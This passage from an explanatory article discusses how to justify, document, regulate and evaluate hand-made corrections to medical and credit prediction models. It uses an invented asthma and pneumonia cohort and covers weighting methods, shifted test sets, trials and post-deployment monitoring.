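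But an expert does not always have to be confident to justify a correction. Suppose the asthmatics' risk without intensive care is 30% if the doctors' explanation is right, and the 7.5% that the model predicts if it is wrong. If the doctors give their explanation a probability of q, their best estimate of the risk is

30% × q + 7.5% × (1 − q).

This is above the hospital's 10% cut-off whenever q is more than 1/9, so the hospital should admit asthmatics even if the doctors think their explanation is probably wrong.

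The reverse correction needs far more confidence. If a model predicted 30% and an expert thought the true figure was 7.5%, the hospital should send those patients home only if the expert's view had a probability above 8/9 of being right. The required confidence depends on the cut-off and the two possible risks, but a correction that removes protection generally needs better evidence than one that adds it. When beds are scarce, adding protection for one group takes it from another, so corrections that add protection also become harder to justify.

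### Cover for manipulation

People who are allowed to change a model for good reasons can abuse that permission. In a lecture on model risk, Osterrieder gives the example of traders who modified a model so that it reported less risk in the "London Whale" affair, which was behind JPMorgan Chase's large trading losses in 2012.

Forbidding edits would not prevent discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and trains its model only on applicants' neighbourhoods, leaving out income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the predictions are well calibrated, yet the bank can refuse creditworthy people because of where they live, without editing anything. Outsiders can more easily question an edit with a recorded reason than a feature that the developer quietly left out.

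A better safeguard is review by someone with nothing to gain. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the US bank regulators the Federal Reserve and the OCC, warned that users seldom challenge a model whose results favour them. It also told banks to prove any claim that an adjustment was cautious, because caution depends on how people use the model. Raising the predicted risk for asthmatics is cautious when a hospital is deciding whom to admit, but it would be harmful if doctors used the same number to reserve a scarce treatment for patients likely to survive.

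### What a written justification should contain

A reviewer needs to know the correction's purpose and size, and what evidence would show that it was a mistake. The table gives an example for the invented cohort.

| Item | Entry for the asthma correction |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send a pneumonia patient home; the hospital admits those above 10% |
| Suspected mechanism | 90% of asthmatics had intensive care, which they would not get at home |
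| Direction and size | Raise the asthmatics' predicted risk from 7.5% to 30% (+1.67 in log odds) |
| People affected | 1,000 asthmatics, whom the hospital would now admit; no change for the other 9,000 patients |
| Accepted loss | Brier score rises from 0.095 to 0.100, AUC falls from 0.517 to 0.483, and the hospital has 1,000 more admissions |
| What would reverse it | Good evidence that fewer than 10% of asthmatics would die without intensive care |

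The entry for size should also include how uncertain the 30% is. The record has to stay with the model, because a developer who retrains the model in two years without knowing about the correction will probably undo it.

### What current rules require

The American bank guidance of 2011 required banks to document adjustments that rested on judgement and to analyse *overrides*, cases where a user ignores or changes a model's output. If users often overrode a model, or consistently improved on it, the bank was to consider revising it. Banks also had to test the original and the adjusted model against real outcomes, and to do more work if the adjusted one was no better. The asthma correction would fail that test both on past patients and after deployment, even though it led to the right decision.

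On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle that independent experts should challenge a model, and it warns about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them. But it does not mention overrides, and it calls for banks to document and justify adjustments only where they customise a vendor's model. It does not cover generative AI, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Central Bank of Bahrain is stricter. It requires banks to identify who approves overrides of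 a credit rating model, track separately how those overrides perform, and monitor cases where someone excluded a variable.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to a device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits corrections that a developer can foresee, such as reapplying a monotone rule whenever the model is retrained, but is less useful for a pattern like the asthma one if it is discovered after release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as non-binding, and RAPS, a society for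 regulatory professionals, reports that most makers of AI devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including those that score people's credit, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to state that level in their instructions. "Appropriate" does not mean the highest possible, so a developer could argue that a corrected model with a lower test score complies, as long as the instructions give the lower figure. No regulator has had to rule on that argument, because the duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was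 to give companies access to the technical standards that will turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into working procedures.

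## How can a correction be checked when the test data share the problem?

A developer cannot justify a correction with the usual test score. The asthmatics in a held-out test set also received prompt care, so a model that rates them as low risk scores better.

A lower score doesn't show that the correction was wrong either. Suppose the invented cohort also contained 1,000 patients with hay fever who died at the same rate as the asthmatics, 7.5%, but would have done so with or without intensive care. Raising the prediction to 30% would be right for the asthmatics and wrong for the hay fever patients. Yet if the model had predicted each group's observed death rate, the Brier score would rise equally in both cases:

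rise in Brier score = (share of patients affected) × (new prediction − observed rate)².

The rise measures the size of the correction, whether or not it is justified. Other checks are more informative, but the most convincing are the hardest to carry out.

### Errors among the affected patients

The easiest check is to calculate the errors separately for different groups. In the cohort, the correction raises the Brier score for asthmatics from 0.069 to 0.120, an increase of 73%, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The overall score rises by only 0.005, so the large increase for asthmatics is easy to miss without separate calculations.

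A developer should expect a correction to increase test error in the group it targets, but an increase in any other group is a warning. For example, a model trained without the asthma column underestimates the risk of patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. These patients didn't get the prompt care that asthmatics did, so comparing the model's predictions with their recorded deaths reveals a real fault in the model.

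This check works only if the developer knows which groups to compare and has labelled them correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used average accuracy across groups to choose among many corrected image models. On one dataset, models with similar scores performed quite differently on new images, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. The model with the highest score was still the best choice. When an automatic method supplied the group labels, choosing by score worked about as well as choosing at random.

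### Proof that a rule holds

A developer who has imposed a rule, such as "asthma may never lower the predicted risk", can test it by adding asthma to each patient's record and checking whether the prediction falls. Even if it falls for none of 1,000 patients, the model could still break the rule for up to about 0.3% of similar patients (at 95% confidence), whereas a proof that the model follows the rule would cover every possible patient.

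In an additive model, simple arithmetic can prove whether the model obeys a rule such as "asthma must never lower the risk score." Suppose asthma adds 0.30 to the score through its own term, between −0.20 and +0.10 through its pair term with age, and between −0.15 and +0.20 through its pair term with blood pressure. Its smallest possible effect is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the model breaks the rule for some combination of age and blood pressure, even if no patient in the records has that combination. Boosted trees and neural networks trained under a monotonicity constraint obey the rule by construction, so a reviewer only has to confirm that the program applied the constraint properly.

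Such a proof shows that the model follows a rule, not that the rule is true of patients. A developer could just as easily prove that a model follows a rule pointing in the wrong direction.

### Test sets in which the pattern is broken

A developer can also test a model on data from different conditions, known as a shifted test set. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, describes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test set contains unfamiliar inputs, such as patients older than any in the training data. In a correlation shift, a misleading pattern from the training data weakens or reverses, and only this kind of shift tests whether a correction was worthwhile.

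In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the task was to classify objects by shape, but colour matched the right answer in 98% of the training data. An ordinary model learned to rely on colour and was about 99% accurate on the training data, but its accuracy fell to 14% when colour matched the answer only 2% of the time. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate in both cases. Going by these figures, the shape-only model would be more accurate if colour matched the answer in fewer than about 82% of future cases.

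Several large studies of real models have seemed to show the opposite. Models that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate on shifted data. If this were always true, a correction that lowered the usual test score would probably make the model worse on other data too.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found exceptions. They took ten neural networks trained on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The pattern became clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another. Among the weaker models, both accuracies rose together, but beyond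 a point, accuracy on familiar data could rise only if accuracy on shifted data fell.

The researchers found similar conflicts, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including the waterbird photographs. They also showed how earlier studies could have missed them. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the conflict was no longer visible. Developers who choose models by accuracy on the original data can also miss it, because they discard the models that would do best under changed conditions.

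The test sets can also be unsuitable for checking a correction. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out when a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern. Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data should not rise together strongly. In most of the popular test sets the paper examines, they did, so a good result on those sets is weak evidence about whether a correction was needed.

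Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss undiagnosed patients. X-rays from a second hospital would not expose this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes, so the developer needs images of collapsed lungs without tubes to test the model.

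Even a suitable test set can hide the problem in its average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used shifted test sets for groups of cases on which models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, even though the trend across the whole set was the opposite.

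To test the asthma correction like this, a developer would need a hospital that gave intensive care to far fewer asthmatics. With the same risks as in the invented cohort, the corrected model would have the better Brier score only if fewer than 45% of asthmatics had intensive care. At a hospital that gave it to 60% of them, 15% of asthmatics would die, which is closer to the faithful model's prediction of 7.5% than to the corrected model's 30%. The faithful model would score better, even though sending asthmatics home would be as dangerous there as anywhere else.

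*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Full intensive care units might have left many asthmatics without the usual treatment. But patients and diseases also change in a pandemic, so a developer couldn't attribute every difference in the death rate to the missing treatment.

### Weighting the patients who went untreated

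Hospital records can sometimes show how well a model's predictions would have matched the outcomes if nobody had received intensive care. Only the untreated patients provide direct evidence of this, and they are not a typical mix. Of the 9,100 patients in the cohort who had no intensive care, only 100 were asthmatics. Statisticians correct for this by giving each of these patients a weight of

1 / P(the action the patient received | X),

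where X stands for the patient's recorded features. An asthmatic had a 100 in 1,000 chance of going without intensive care, so each of the 100 counts as ten people, and their 30 deaths count as 300 deaths among 1,000 asthmatics. The other 9,000 patients all went without intensive care, so each counts once.

| Patients used for the test | Brier score, faithful model | Brier score, corrected model | AUC, faithful model | AUC, corrected model |
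|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with recorded outcomes | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Untreated patients, no weights | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| Untreated patients, weighted | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.424 | 0.576 |

With weights, the corrected model is clearly better, but the comparison is too favourable to it because its prediction of 30% came from the same 100 asthmatics. A fair test would estimate the risk from one set of patients and check it on another.

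The method also works for hand-edited models. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) explains that researchers can estimate this kind of performance however the model was fitted, and even if its formula is wrong.

The weights give the wrong answer if doctors based their treatment decisions on something missing from the records. Suppose 600 of the asthmatics looked seriously ill and 400 looked fairly well, and doctors mostly left those who looked well untreated.

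| How the asthmatics looked | Total | Untreated | Deaths among the untreated | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 600 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Fairly well | 400 | 80 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | | 450 |

If the records include how ill each patient looked, weighting the untreated asthmatics gives the correct estimate that 45% of asthmatics would have died without intensive care. Without that information, every untreated asthmatic gets a weight of ten and the estimate is 30%, so a model that predicted 30% would seem perfectly calibrated. The error would not matter to a hospital that admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, but it could matter to one that has to decide who gets the last bed.

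Even with good records, the 45% depends heavily on the 20 untreated patients who looked seriously ill. One more death among them would raise the figure by three percentage points. If doctors had treated all 600, the records would contain no evidence about how such patients do without treatment, and weighting the data could not replace it.

*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating what would happen if treatment became less likely instead of stopping altogether. For example, cutting the asthmatics' odds of intensive care to a tenth would lower the share treated from 90% to 47%. Doctors would still treat the patients they always treat, which makes the estimate more reliable, but it no longer predicts what would happen if a hospital sent people home.

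In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) extended the weighting to treatments that continue over time. To test predictions for people who never start a treatment, they follow each patient's record only until treatment begins and give extra weight to similar patients who remain untreated. They cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under a chosen treatment, none of which had assessed the accuracy of its predictions.

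In simulations where the researchers knew the truth, the weighted scores were correct. Unweighted scores, calculated only from patients who happened to follow the treatment plan, could make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. When the researchers broke the method's assumptions, the weighted scores became biased too, but they were still closer to the truth than the unweighted scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

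They also applied the method to 43,190 people waiting for a liver transplant in the United States. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the waiting list, within three years. The average risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, scoring 0.749 on a version of the AUC for outcomes that happen over time, but scored only 0.561 for risk with one. Someone allocating a liver could therefore rely on the models more for identifying who is in danger without a transplant than for predicting who will do well after one.

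Nobody can use weights to check the asthma correction on the original pneumonia records, because those records don't show who had intensive care. Where treatment is recorded, a developer can first use the weights to estimate an effect that trials have already measured. If the estimate is in the opposite direction from the trial result, the records probably lack important information about why doctors treated people, and the developer should not use the weights to judge whether a correction is good.

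### Models that assess their own benefits

Calculating the benefit of a correction from the corrected model itself doesn't test the assumptions behind the correction. In the invented cohort, the corrected model prevents 250 deaths if 30% of asthmatics would die without intensive care and 5% with it. But a developer would have corrected the model because she believed those figures. If they are wrong, the 250 is wrong too, and she can't tell from the calculation.

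Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, identified 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under decisions nobody had made.

Such estimates tend to be too optimistic. Suppose refugees have a 50% chance of finding work in each of ten cities, but a model's estimate for each city is 10 percentage points too high or too low at random. If officials send each refugee to the city with the highest estimate, the estimate for the chosen city will nearly always be 60%, even though the real chance is 50%. This is called the winner's curse, because the option that looks best is often the one the model has overestimated most.

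Bastani and colleagues built a more realistic simulation of refugee placement in which no method could do better than random assignment, yet the usual evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since produced new estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions.

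Bastani and colleagues show that such estimates can't be trusted just because the model is accurate, or because a second model, trained on separate data, evaluated the decisions, though researchers often offer these defences. Two models of the same type can make the same mistakes even when they are trained on data from different people, and accuracy on past decisions doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones. Bastani and colleagues recommend applying the weighting method to data from a randomised trial, limited to people whose data weren't used to choose the decisions. Researchers running a trial know each person's chance of treatment because they set it.

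### Randomised comparisons

The best test is to randomly assign doctors to use either the original model or the corrected one, and compare how their patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this type of trial for prediction models in general, but with only some caregivers having access to a model. The trial that the pneumonia researchers proposed in 1997 would also have compared a model with no model, so it could have shown whether the model helped, but not how much of the benefit came from a correction.

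Only patients about whom the two models disagree can reveal a difference between them. In the cohort, these are the asthmatics, of whom 30% would die under one model and 5% under the other. About 35 asthmatics in each group would usually be enough to detect this difference. If the researchers counted deaths among all patients, they would be comparing death rates of 12.9% and 10.4% and would need about 2,600 patients in each group. Both sample sizes would need to be larger in practice, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

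No hospital should run this trial, since it would send half of the asthmatics home based on a model that doctors believe is dangerous. A trial is easier to defend when experts disagree about which model is better, or when mistakes do less harm. Researchers could also show doctors written cases with advice from one model or the other. This would show whether the correction changes their decisions, but not whether it improves patients' health.

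The design of a trial can affect its result. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a defendant's risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might then ignore the scores, even though she would have used them if she had seen them in every case. Raji and Liu suggest that people may also stop following a model because it flags more cases than they can deal with or because they see it make mistakes.

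Both could happen with the asthma correction. The corrected model recommends 1,000 more admissions, which may be more than the hospital can manage. Its predicted death rate of 30% will also look like a mistake once doctors have admitted the asthmatics and only 5% die, so doctors may stop trusting the model because its advice worked. Giving each doctor only one of the two models would at least keep one model's advice from affecting how a doctor responds to the other's.

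A trial may also find no difference because people ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely disregarded it, so even a good correction to the tool would have made little difference.

### Using an earlier trial to judge a new model

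Developers can rarely run a new trial every time they change a model. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use the results of an earlier trial to calculate a range for the new model's effect.

Suppose 1,000 patients took part in a trial of a model that diagnoses collapsed lungs, and 65 died. The corrected model would have given 900 of them the same diagnosis, and 45 of those 900 died in the trial. If doctors trusted both models equally, the same 45 would have died with the corrected model. Nobody knows how the other 100 patients would have fared, so the total with the corrected model could be anywhere from 45 to 145 deaths.

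Zhang and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that a correct diagnosis never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Suppose the corrected model is right about 80 of the 100 patients, of whom 16 died in the trial, and wrong about the other 20, of whom 4 died. Under the corrected model, at most 16 of the 80 and at least 4 of the 20 would die. The total is then between 49 and 81 deaths. The original model's 65 deaths fall within this range, so the developer still cannot tell which model is better, but she can rule out a total as high as 145.

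The full method also allows for doctors trusting one model more than the other. It assumes that greater trust helps when a model is right and does harm when it is wrong. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but can't prove them. So far, the researchers have tested the method only in a partly simulated study.

The method requires a correct answer that the prediction does not affect. The model's prediction doesn't change whether a lung has collapsed, and doctors can often establish the truth later, so the method suits a correction for chest tubes. It doesn't suit the asthma correction, because whether an asthmatic dies depends partly on the model's prediction.

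### Monitoring a corrected model

As in the invented cohort, a successful correction can make a model look worse once doctors act on it and prevent the deaths it predicts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model that warns when hospital patients are getting worse. They assumed that doctors treated more of the patients it flagged and that the treatment worked. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed.

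Scoring the model only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that once doctors follow a model, the untreated are mostly people it rated as low risk. A hospital could hide the predictions for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the model.

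They propose adding the prevented cases back instead. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 16 of them become seriously ill, so that it seems to be right only 16% of the time. Because of its warnings, doctors treated 80 patients they would otherwise have left untreated, and the treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. The share who would have become ill without the warnings is

16% + (80 × 30%) / 100 = 40%.

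The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed the treatment lowered the risk by 20 points, it would calculate 32%. Ansari and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effect. In a real hospital, unrecorded reasons for treatment could bias the estimated effect just as they bias the weights.

Hospitals can also track what happens to patients. For the asthma correction, they would record how many asthmatics doctors admit and how many die, including those sent home. In the cohort, deaths among asthmatics should fall from 7.5% to 5% as the last tenth of them start receiving intensive care. But van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes at the same time, such as a better drug, can also improve outcomes. They add that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI seem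 to focus on predictive accuracy, which can't show whether patients are better off.

A hospital can notice when a correction wrongly lowers a group's predicted risk, because it sends those patients home and can count the deaths that follow. A correction that wrongly raises the risk is much harder to notice, because the patients get treatment they didn't need and do well. Once every asthmatic has intensive care and 5% die, the records look the same whether 30% or 5% would have died without it. An unnecessary correction could therefore stay in use for years, taking up beds that other patients need.
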